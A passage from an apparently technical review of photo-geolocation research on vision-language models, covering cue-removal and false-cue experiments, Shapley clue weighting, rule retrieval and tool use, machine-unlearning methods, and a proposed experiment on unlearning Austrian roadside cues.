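Shi and colleagues also compared hiding cues with falsifying them, on 525 outdoor photos from several collections. They excluded famous landmarks and anything that directly gave away the location. Their program, GeoShift, uses a photo's true location to choose a distant place with similar climate, terrain and building density, then changes about three details to match that place. To move a harbour scene from San Diego to Sydney, it renamed a ship, changed the word "Berkeley" to "Sydney", altered a caption about California, replaced the American flag with an Australian one, and added a faint watermark with a Sydney address and date.

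The table shows the share of photos that GPT-5-mini, with web search, placed within each distance of the true location.

| Version of the photo | 1 km | 25 km | 750 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.0% | 48.4% | 78.7% |
| Revealing clues removed | 10.9% | 44.0% | 75.4% |
| Faint watermark naming a false place | 15.6% | 43.6% | 72.4% |
| Matching false clues | 2.5% | 9.1% | 35.6% |

Again, removing clues did little harm, while false clues did a great deal. The same editing program produced all the false clues in each photo, so a model that treats a ship's name, a sign and a flag as three independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident that the photo shows Sydney. The experiment can't confirm that this happened, because Shi and colleagues did not test false clues that contradict one another.

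When cues were removed, GPT-5-mini lost about a third of its accuracy within 1 km, a tenth within 25 km, and a twenty-fifth within 750 km. The number of useful cues therefore seems to depend on how exact the answer has to be. Roads, plants and buildings can all indicate a country, so losing one matters little, but often only a shop name or a street sign identifies the street.

The true location often remained among GPT-5-mini's candidates. When the model could give three guesses for each falsified photo, at least one was within 25 km for 27.1 per cent of the photos, compared with 9.1 per cent when it could give only one. Extra guesses would help with any photo, but they would have helped little if the model had relied entirely on the false clues.

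Shi and colleagues then asked the models to ignore individual clues and match the photo's overall appearance to similar places. If the models' accuracy depended mainly on overall appearance, this should have helped a lot, because the edits left most of each scene unchanged. GPT-5-mini's accuracy within 25 km did not improve, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose only from 12.0 to 15.6 per cent. This counts against the idea that models rely mainly on overall appearance for city-level guesses, provided that they can ignore a sign when asked to. Models also did somewhat better when told to look for and discard conflicting clues. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy within 200 km rose from 21.5 to 31.8 per cent.

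The model still located some photos precisely despite the edits. In 65 per cent of these, it noticed that the clues conflicted and rejected the false ones, as o3 did with the false GPS coordinates. In the other 35 per cent, a landmark or something equally distinctive still revealed the location. These percentages are consistent with the 20 photos that Gemini 3 Flash still placed within a kilometre, so they would represent only about 13 and 7 photos.

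### Text that belongs somewhere else

*SIGNPOST-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran a much larger experiment that changed only the writing in a scene. It showed 20 models 5,111 pictures and four edited versions of each, with up to three pieces of text changed per edit. The blank version removed the text, the compatible version replaced it with text that suited the area, the unrelated version used text from another language or script, and the conflicting version named a real place on a different continent.

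A guess d kilometres from the true location earns 100 × e^(−0.005d) points, which is 100 for a perfect guess and 50 for one about 139 km away. The table gives the average score of the 20 models and the change in average error compared with the blank version.

| Version of the text | Average score | Change in error from blank |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.1 | – |
| Blank | 37.7 | – |
| Compatible | 44.4 | 379 km smaller |
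| Unrelated | 30.7 | 959 km larger |
| Conflicting | 29.9 | 1,577 km larger |

Removing the text lowered the score by 9 points, and false place names lowered it by another 8. The unrelated text was almost as harmful as the false place names. It named no particular place, but its script could still mislead. For example, a shop sign in Thai script on a Dutch street is a false cue to the country. The compatible text recovered most of the loss from removing the original text, which suggests that much of the value of signs comes from their language and style, apart from the names on them.

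The loss from removing text was also larger when the text was more specific. It was 4 points for pictures with only generic text such as global brand names, 9 points where the text indicated a language or culture, and 14 points where it named a street, district or unique business. The formula predicts this order because more specific text has a higher likelihood ratio.

Even so, among the pictures whose false place name had known coordinates, only 6.5 to 20.1 per cent of guesses were within 50 km of that place, depending on the model. Every model's guesses moved closer to it on average, but only 45 to 61 per cent of each model's individual guesses did, so a limited number of very large jumps produced much of the average shift. Models often seem to either accept a false name or largely disregard it, perhaps depending on how much other evidence the scene contains. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the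 false name in 20.0 per cent of one set of Flickr photos but in only 1.7 per cent of the Google Street View images, though the writing may also have been more prominent in the Flickr photos.

A larger model can be easier to mislead. Qwen3-VL-235B scored higher than Qwen3-VL-30B on the original pictures (42.8 against 38.9 points) but lower on those with conflicting text (25.5 against 29.0). Li, Liu and colleagues suggest that models learn strong associations with place names from written text, and that these can outweigh less direct visual evidence. If so, knowledge of place names would influence the models' answers more than knowledge of bollards or plants.

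Detecting a conflict did not reliably help either. A prompt that warned Gemini 2.5 Flash about conflicting evidence raised the share of conflicts it detected from 14.2 to 49.0 per cent, but its score fell slightly, from 38.3 to 37.3. The model often detected the conflict and still failed to find a better location, although on the visual-reasoning view, checking a guess against the picture should correct such mistakes. Only two models were tested this way, and in the main experiment models were asked for coordinates without written reasoning.

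A model can reason well and still follow a false sign. If a sign really has a ratio of 1,000, it should outweigh four weak cues. But real signs often name distant places. One picture in the benchmark comes from Holland, Michigan, where genuine text may suggest the Netherlands. A careful reasoner would therefore not treat a place name as decisive when the road and the buildings suggest a different place.

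### Sharing the credit among clues

Removing a cue measures what it adds when all the others are present. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, instead averages what a cue adds over every order in which the cues could appear. Qian and colleagues used it in EarthWhere to weight the clues for each street-level puzzle:

wᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|C| − |S| − 1)! / |C|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

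C is the full set of clues, and the sum covers every subset S that leaves out clue i. |S| and |C| are the numbers of clues in S and C. v(S) is the quality, from 0 to 1, of the answer that someone could reach with only the clues in S. The last bracket is the improvement from adding clue i to S, and the factor before it is the share of all possible orders of the clues in which exactly those in S come before clue i.

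The two methods can give very different results. In the worked example, when all five cues are present, removing the decisive cue lowers the country's probability by 7 points, and removing a weak one lowers it by less than a tenth of a point. If v(S) is the probability of the country, the Shapley value of the decisive cue is about 57 points and that of each weak cue is about 10. The five values add up to the whole rise in probability, from 2 to almost 100 per cent.

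EarthWhere's weights are best understood as one model's estimate of how useful each clue was in an argument. They do not measure what happens inside the tested models, and Qian and colleagues edited no images to calculate them. Instead, they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the list of clues, the correct answer, any hint and a written account of the reasoning, and asked it to estimate how good an answer each combination of clues would allow. They also asked Gemini to calculate the Shapley values itself, so the weights may contain arithmetic errors.

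Using these weights instead of a plain count of clues slightly strengthened the weak correlation between a model's use of clues and the quality of its answers. The correlation rose by 0.03 on average and was higher in 13 of the 16 model settings. Clues therefore probably differ in importance. Qian and colleagues also noticed that models often used several clues correctly but missed a decisive one, which the weaker clues did not make up for, and gave the wrong answer.

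### One hidden cue and all the hidden text

Hiding the top cue reduced o3's city accuracy by about a tenth, while hiding all text appeared to roughly halve it in the test on IMAGEO-Bench. These results are compatible because a street may contain many text cues, such as a shop name, a road sign, a telephone number and several number plates. Covering one leaves the others, which usually still reveal the language.

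In the worked example, removing the four weak cues one after another lowers the probability from 93 to 71, 33, 9 and 2 per cent. The second removal lowers it more than the first because less evidence remains. The *SIGNPOST-Bench* result lies in between, as one would expect. Removing up to three pieces of text lowered the average score by a fifth. However, the three experiments used different pictures and measures, and the IMAGEO-Bench test may not have involved any editing.

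GeoCloak may also have understated the effect of hiding one cue, because it ranked small objects above informative ones. Even a visible sign is often far from decisive. In *TimeSpot* (2026), three models named the right country for 39 to 75 per cent of the 236 photos whose main cue was road signs or language, and placed only 10 to 33 per cent within 200 km of the true location.

### A test with pairs of cues

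None of these experiments removed two cues separately and then together, which is what it would take to find out how a model combines them. Researchers would need four versions of each picture: one with both cues, one with only cue A, one with only cue B, and one with neither. They could ask the model many times to choose between two countries and calculate its odds for the correct one from the answers. They would then compare

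interaction = (odds with both × odds with neither) / (odds with only A × odds with only B)

If the model multiplies the two ratios, the interaction is 1. For two of the four weak cues in the worked example, it is (12.5 × 0.5) / (2.5 × 2.5) = 1. If the cues are complete substitutes with a joint ratio of 5, removing either one changes nothing and removing both divides the odds by 5, so the interaction is 0.2. If they are useful only together, like English signs and coconut palms in the Philippines, the interaction is above 1. Accuracy alone would not separate these cases, because percentages don't change by equal steps even when a model multiplies the ratios.

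The researchers could calculate the correct interaction from a large labelled collection of Street View images by counting how often each cue, and both together, appear in the two countries. They would need some pairs with a common cause, such as two plants of the same dry climate, and some that depend on separate rules, such as a bollard and a number plate. A model that always multiplies the effects of the two cues would have an interaction of 1 for both kinds of pair and would be overconfident about the plants. A model that allows for the common cause would have a lower interaction for the plants only. If a model relied on overall appearance, removing a bollard or a plate would hardly change its odds, and the interaction would also be close to 1. To detect this, the researchers would also have to report the effect of removing each cue alone.

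The most useful pair of cues to test would be a place name and a bollard. If the model multiplies the evidence from each cue, removing the bollard should change its odds for a location by the same factor whether or not the name is visible. If the model ignores bollards whenever it can read a name, removing the bollard should matter only when the name is hidden.

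## Adding and unlearning regional cue knowledge

Researchers can edit a picture to change the evidence a model receives, or they can change what the model knows about regional cues by giving it written rules or training it to forget some cues. If missing cue knowledge limits accuracy, written rules should help even though the model's weights stay the same.

### Written rules for a fixed model

Before current vision-language models existed, *G^3* (Luo, Biamby and colleagues, 2022) used 3,832 sentences from a GeoGuessr players' guide to help a program choose which of 90 countries a Street View image came from. The program scored every sentence for relevance to the image and averaged the sentences' encodings, weighted by score. It then combined this average with the image's own encoding to pick a country. The table shows how often it picked the right country when built on an older image classifier,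 with and without CLIP.

| Text given to the program | Older classifier | Older classifier and CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3% | 64.5% |
| Random news sentences | 65.6% | 60.4% |
| Guidebook | 67.3% | 63.6% |
| Guidebook, with training in which sentences to use | 69.7% | 70.3% |

The guidebook alone made little difference, no more than about the variation between repeated training runs. The clear gain came from teaching the program which sentences to use. This training counted a picture from Thailand as a match for every sentence that mentioned Thailand. That gives the program the correct country again in another form, so it might help even if the sentences contained nothing else useful. Swapping the descriptions between countries while keeping the country names would test this, but the comparison does not include that test.

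*NAVIG* (2025) later drew on two players' guides for the search component of its system. *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* provides a more direct test. Its system, GeoSkill, adds written rules to Qwen3.5-122B-A10B without changing the model's weights. GPT-5.2 first turned champion players' explanations into 1,080 short rules. Each rule lists visible cues, a region, and a confidence value based on how sure the player sounded.

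For a new picture, Qwen describes the visible features and a search program retrieves the seven most relevant rules. GeoSkill arranges these in a graph that runs from broad regions to local details, and Qwen uses them to answer. GPT-5.2 also analysed failed guesses and added, merged and deleted rules over three rounds, leaving 1,425 rules. The table shows results on GeoRC, the benchmark with champions' explanations.

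| Rules given to Qwen | Within 25 km | Within 200 km |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 24.4% |
| Random rules | 11.8% | 27.1% |
| Relevant rules, without the full graph | 14.6% | 30.7% |
| Relevant rules, in shuffled order | 15.4% | 32.1% |
| Complete system | 16.5% | 34.2% |

The complete system placed almost 10 percentage points more scenes within 200 km than Qwen without rules. Random rules produced less than a third of that gain, so most of it depended on the rules' content. Shuffling relevant rules lowered the score by only 2 points, which could be chance on a benchmark of about 500 scenes. The content of the rules therefore mattered more than the order of the reasoning steps, as one would expect if Qwen lacked cue knowledge.

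However, the rules may include some of the answers. GeoRC organises its scenes by game and round, and each rule is labelled with the game and round it came from. If some rules came from the champions' explanations of the test scenes, a relevant rule could describe the same picture that Qwen had to locate. The other benchmarks in the paper would be less prone to this problem, but the comparison of rule types covers only GeoRC.

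The champions' 1,080 original rules also did little by themselves. Qwen placed 12.5 per cent of scenes within 25 km with these rules, compared with 10.9 per cent without any. The rest of the improvement came after GPT-5.2 revised them. Qwen's explanations agreed with the experts' slightly less with the original rules (a precision of 52.1) than with none (55.7).

Some of the revised rules are about weak cues. One is that banana plants and palms beside a narrow concrete lane are common across the tropics, so Qwen should look for the language, the driving side or the style of utility pole before choosing a region. Such a rule might have kept GPT-5 from mistaking Indonesia for the Philippines. The rule is cue knowledge, but it also prompts the model to check other evidence, so GeoSkill changes reasoning somewhat as well as knowledge.

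### Looking facts up

A system can also look up facts when it needs them. In *LocationAgent*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue that a model should do the reasoning and leave fact-checking to outside tools. In their system, a model called the Reasoner selects what to investigate, tools gather evidence, and a Recorder tracks the candidates and findings. The tools include text recognition, reference collections on infrastructure and culture, web search, and similar-image search.

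They tested it on 300 user-uploaded photos from China that players had managed to locate. The base model was ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Vision.

| Version | Within 1 km | Within 25 km | Within 200 km | Right city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no tools | 2.0% | 47.7% | 64.3% | 58.0% |
| Without image search | 21.3% | 43.7% | 99.0% | 49.7% |
| Without text search | 36.3% | 76.2% | 100.0% | 75.3% |
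| Complete system | 54.3% | 82.0% | 100.0% | 84.7% |

Without image search, the system named the right city less often than the base model alone. Li, Xiao and colleagues attribute this to their instructions, which forbid any guess that the retrieved evidence does not support. A search for cities with very tall buildings, for example, returns too many candidates to identify the right one. The instructions prevented the system from using what the base model had learned in training, which the base model could use on its own.

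The large gain from image search provides little evidence about regional cues. An image search can match a picture's overall appearance, so the search engine may be doing the recognition. The photos also came from a public section of the Chinese game Tuxun, where players discuss where each was taken. The paper does not state whether the researchers prevented the search from returning the test photo or its solution.

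Some of the figures also conflict. According to the paper, the city that the system named always matched the city at its coordinates, so names and coordinates should be equally accurate. But the reported accuracy is 84.7 per cent for names and 100 per cent for coordinates. The general finding that searching helped to find the exact spot agrees with the tests of map tools, but the size of the gain is doubtful.

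Looking facts up helps less when a model already performs well. When Mao and colleagues gave 13 models web search in their copy of Street View, seven improved on the championship rounds and only four improved on the researchers' own locations. Kimi K2.5's average on the championship rounds rose from 2,016 to 3,999 points, largely because it declined to answer far less often. Gemini 3.5 Flash spent its steps searching and scored zero in all 42 rounds. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model, gained about 200 points on the championship rounds and lost about 170 on the other set, but both changes were small enough to be due to chance.

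Adding facts to a model can show that it lacked them. To test whether its existing accuracy depends on similar facts, researchers have to remove some of those facts.

### How unlearning works

Unlearning is further training that aims to remove chosen knowledge from a model and keep the rest. The developer prepares a forget set of questions the model should no longer be able to answer and a retain set of questions it should still answer as before. *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds that the model should keep its general ability to understand pictures and text, including on material in neither set.

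Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, give the basic objective as

L = −λ_f L_f + λ_r L_r

where L_f is the model's average loss on the forget set and L_r its average loss on the retain set. Training makes L as small as possible. The minus sign means that this raises the loss on the forget set, while the second term keeps the loss on the retain set low. The weights λ_f and λ_r set the balance.

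A common loss for a single answer is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. If the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to Austria for an Austrian bollard, the loss is 0.11. If it chooses at random among five countries, as it would with no information about the bollard, p is 0.2 and the loss is 1.61. The loss has no upper limit, so training to increase it can continue past this point until, for example, p is 0.01 and the loss is 4.61. The model then avoids the right answer, which it can do consistently only if something in its weights still identifies that answer.

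### What current methods remove and damage

Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, tested nine unlearning methods on things that models had learned in their original training. Their benchmark, GEMMU, covers 139 people, landmarks, makes of car and fruits. The researchers used separate pictures of each for training and testing, because a model can learn to fail on particular photos of Tokyo Tower and still recognise the tower from another angle. They asked some questions with a picture and others in text alone, using the thing's name.

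The table shows Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions, averaged over the four categories. Gradient ascent only raises the loss on the forget set, while gradient difference also trains on the retain set. SCRUB moves the model's answers away from a frozen copy's answers on the forget set and towards them on the retain set. RMU pushes the activations in one layer towards a random pattern for the forget set and holds them steady for the retain set.

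| Method | Forget set, picture | Forget set, text | Retain set, picture | Retain set, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 88.8% | 86.3% | 86.7% | 85.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 67.8% | 66.0% | 64.8% | 67.9% |
| Gradient difference | 13.9% | 31.1% | 56.7% | 68.1% |
| SCRUB | 3.1% | 41.2% | 84.1% | 87.0% |
| RMU | 2.5% | 83.9% | 84.3% | 85.3% |

Gradient ascent damaged both sets about equally, so its effect was not selective. Gradient difference made the model forget far more of the target, but also lost 30 points on pictures the model should still have identified. SCRUB and RMU did little damage to the retained knowledge on these questions. But after RMU, the model could still answer text questions about things it no longer identified in pictures. Chew and colleagues conclude that the model kept the facts about these things but lost the link between those facts and how the things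 look.

A model that lost this link for bollards could still state the rule for recognising Austrian bollards but fail to apply it to a photograph. Unlearning would then seem to have failed if the model were tested only with text, and to have removed the knowledge if it were tested only with pictures.

The scores of 2.5 and 3.1 per cent are also lower than expected from guessing on a multiple-choice question with a few options, so they are not evidence that the models simply lacked the knowledge. The models may have avoided the right answers or stopped giving usable ones.

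*Null Space Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning* (2026) reports similar side effects. In its comparison of example answers, earlier methods often failed to erase the target and sometimes harmed the model's understanding of unrelated pictures, and some answers contained grammatical errors. The paper reports that its own method was more selective.

Knowledge from a model's original training seems harder to remove than facts added recently. Chew and colleagues trained models on invented landmarks, then trained them to unlearn both the invented landmarks and real ones. Accuracy on the invented landmarks dropped sharply in the first pass through the training data, while accuracy on the real ones declined much more slowly. Many earlier tests used invented people or facts, so their results may understate how hard it would be to unlearn regional cues such as bollards.

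The researchers also derive a minimum for the damage to other knowledge:

damage ≥ μγ² / (2K²) − ε₀γ / K

Here γ is how much the score on the unwanted knowledge must fall. K is the most this score can change per unit of weight movement, so the weights must move by at least γ / K. Moving them by δ does at least μδ² / 2 − ε₀δ of damage, where μ measures how strongly other knowledge depends on the same weights and ε₀ allows for small improvements. Substituting δ = γ / K gives the formula. If ε₀ is zero, doubling γ quadruples the minimum damage.

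The derivation assumes that every change to the weights harms other knowledge, which Chew and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. If the cue-knowledge view is right, this assumption is false for regional cues.

### When the forgotten fact is in the prompt

If a model has lost only a fact, it should still be able to use that fact when someone provides it. Peng and colleagues tested this by making text models unlearn facts about fictional authors, then asking about those facts with the answers included in the prompt.

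All six unlearning methods tested weakened models' ability to answer questions when the answer was supplied. On Qwen3-8B, RMU reduced the score on these questions to 0.05 out of 1, and some of the model's replies were strings of repeated syllables. The model still scored 0.59 on general questions, about the same as with the other methods, so ordinary tests of retained ability would have missed the problem.

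Their remedy adds a third term to the objective:

J = −λ_f L_f + λ_r L_r + λ_c C

C = average of KL( p_w(· | q, c) ‖ p_orig(· | q, c) )

Here q is a question about a forgotten fact and c is a passage that states the fact. The original model assigns each possible reply a probability p_orig, and the model in training assigns it p_w. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ. The new term therefore trains the model to use a supplied fact as the original model would.

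With this term, RMU's score with the fact supplied rose from 0.05 to 0.97, while its score without the fact was still only 0.01. General performance fell slightly, from 0.59 to 0.57. The other two methods that Peng and colleagues modified also scored at least 0.95 with the fact supplied.

These results come from text models with up to 8 billion weights, and the supplied passage usually contained the answer. Applying a rule about bollards to a photograph is harder than repeating an answer, because the model must also find the bollard and compare it with the description. A model could therefore pass the text test and still fail on photographs.

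A prompt may also bring back knowledge that was still in the weights. Peng and colleagues cite earlier work in which descriptions of a forgotten concept led a model to recover it. They also cite *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* by Hu and colleagues (2025), which describes how further training on harmless material can "jog the memory" of an unlearned model. If brief training on a few facts also restores other facts that were not in the training material, the model must have kept those other facts in some form. How readily this would happen with regional cues is unknown.

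### A proposed experiment with Austrian roadside cues

No published study appears to have made a vision-language model unlearn regional cues, so the following design is a proposal. It would remove a model's knowledge of Austrian bollards, road lines, utility poles, road signs and number plates. Researchers need access to the weights, which rules out most commercial models. Qwen3-VL-8B would be a reasonable start because others have already used it in unlearning tests. If it knows too few Austrian cues, researchers could use a larger open-weight model.

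The experiment would have six steps:

1. Show the model close-ups of Austrian roadside objects and ask which country they come from, with neighbouring countries as the other options. Ask about the same objects in text. Keep only the cues that the model knows.
2. Make a forget set from these questions, with half of the close-ups held back for testing.
3. Make a retain set from roadside objects in other countries, questions about the shape and colour of the Austrian objects, and general questions about pictures.
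4. Train with the three-part objective until accuracy on the held-back close-ups is about what guessing would give, then stop.
5. Test the model on whole scenes from Austria and elsewhere, on descriptions of the same objects, and on charts, diagrams and visual puzzles.
6. Repeat the location tests with the lost rules in the prompt.

The first step matters because *Confess What You Know* (2026) found that when the forget set included material the model had never learned, unlearning removed little of the target knowledge and severely reduced general ability. If a model can't tell Austrian poles from Czech ones, its forget set should therefore not include Austrian poles.

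The forget set should contain only close-ups of roadside cues. If it included whole Austrian scenes, the model might learn to avoid answering "Austria" for any Alpine village, and so lose its recognition of Austria's overall look along with its cue knowledge. The retain set should also exclude Austrian scenes, because training on them would protect that recognition. The test would then show whether losing the roadside cues affects the model's answers on whole scenes when neither set includes them.

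The Austrian test scenes should fall into three groups: those in which experts consider a roadside object the only good cue, those with no useful roadside object, and those with a legible place name. The scenes from elsewhere should include many from Slovenia and Germany. A model that has merely stopped answering "Austria" would do no worse on those, and might do better, while keeping all its knowledge of Austrian bollards.

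*Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) offers a useful way to check whether a model has forgotten a fact. It uses the original questions, reworded versions, questions that need the fact as one step in a longer chain, and questions about neighbouring facts, all with pictures and in text. For a bollard, a chained question could show a close-up and ask for the capital of the country where that type is standard. If a model fails the direct question about an Austrian bollard but answers "Vienna" to the chained one, it has not forgotten which country the bollard comes from.

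The researchers should also train a second copy of the model to forget an equal number of unrelated things, such as varieties of fruit. If that copy gets as much worse at locating Austrian scenes as the first, the cause is general damage. They should repeat both kinds of training several times, with settings chosen separately for each method. Chew and colleagues found that changing the learning rate alone changed which of two methods did better.

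### Restoring the rules

In the last step, the prompt should contain rules for Austria and its neighbours, in the same format. If it contained rules for Austria alone, the name itself might encourage the model to answer "Austria". The original model should receive the same prompt, because the rules may help it too. The share of the lost accuracy that the prompt restores is then

share restored = 1 − (O_rules − U_rules) / (O − U)

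where O and U are the accuracies of the original and unlearned models without the rules, and O_rules and U_rules are their accuracies with them. Suppose that unlearning lowers accuracy on Austrian scenes from 70 to 40 per cent. With the rules, the original model scores 73 and the unlearned one 67. The gap has shrunk from 30 points to 6, so the prompt has restored 80 per cent of the loss. If the rules had raised both scores by the same amount, the share restored would be zero.

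A high share would show that the model can still find the objects, compare them with a description and combine the evidence. Its reasoning would have survived, and a written rule could replace what was missing. This result would not prove that the knowledge had left the weights, since the prompt might have reactivated it. The third term in the objective adds to this concern, because it could teach the model to suppress its knowledge except when the prompt contains a rule.

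Two further tests would help separate these cases. The researchers could give the model only the bollard rules and check whether it also recognises Austrian number plates again. If it does, the prompt has revived knowledge that it did not supply. They could also swap the Austrian and Slovenian bollard rules in the prompt. In a scene with little other evidence, a model that relies on the prompt should place an Austrian bollard in Slovenia, whereas one whose old knowledge has returned should still answer Austria.

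If supplying the facts restored only a small share of the lost performance, the result would be harder to interpret. The model might no longer see the objects well enough, which the description test would reveal. It might also have lost the ability to use supplied facts, as the text models did. To check this, the researchers could describe a bollard in words, supply the rules and ask for the country. If the model succeeds but still can't use the rules with a photograph, the problem lies in connecting the words to the picture.

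### What each view predicts

The table gives the result that each view predicts if the training removes the roadside cues and does little general damage.

| Test after unlearning | Cue knowledge | Visual reasoning | Appearance recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austrian scenes where a roadside object is the only good cue | Large fall | Smaller fall, with wrong guesses mostly in neighbouring countries | Little change |
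| Austrian scenes without useful roadside objects | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Scenes in other countries | Little change, except some confusion with Austria | Little change | Little change |
| Describing the same objects | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Charts, diagrams and puzzles | Little change | Little change, unless geolocation falls sharply everywhere | Little change |
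| Austrian scenes with the lost rules in the prompt | Most of the loss returns | Any loss caused by missing facts returns | Little to restore |

The first row best distinguishes the views. Under the cue-knowledge view, painting a bollard out of a picture removes one term from the formula for combining cues, and so does deleting the bollard's entry from the model's stored knowledge. A model that has unlearned the bollard should therefore do about as well on the original picture as the original model does on the edited one. If it does much worse, the unlearning has removed more than the cue. If neither change affects accuracy, the model did not need the bollard in that scene.

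Researchers could then increase λ_f in stages and plot accuracy on Austrian scenes against accuracy on charts and puzzles. If geolocation relies on cue knowledge, accuracy on Austrian scenes should fall well before accuracy on charts and puzzles. If it relies on visual reasoning, accuracy on Austrian scenes should fall substantially only when accuracy on charts and puzzles also falls.

As a final test, the researchers could briefly retrain the unlearned model on some of the forgotten cues, such as the bollards, and measure whether its knowledge of the others returns. For comparison, they could teach the original model an equal number of invented bollard designs and count how many examples it needs. If the unlearned model relearns the Austrian bollards from far fewer examples, or recognises the number plates again without seeing any examples of them, the unlearning had hidden the knowledge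 rather than removed it, and anyone with the weights could restore it with little training.
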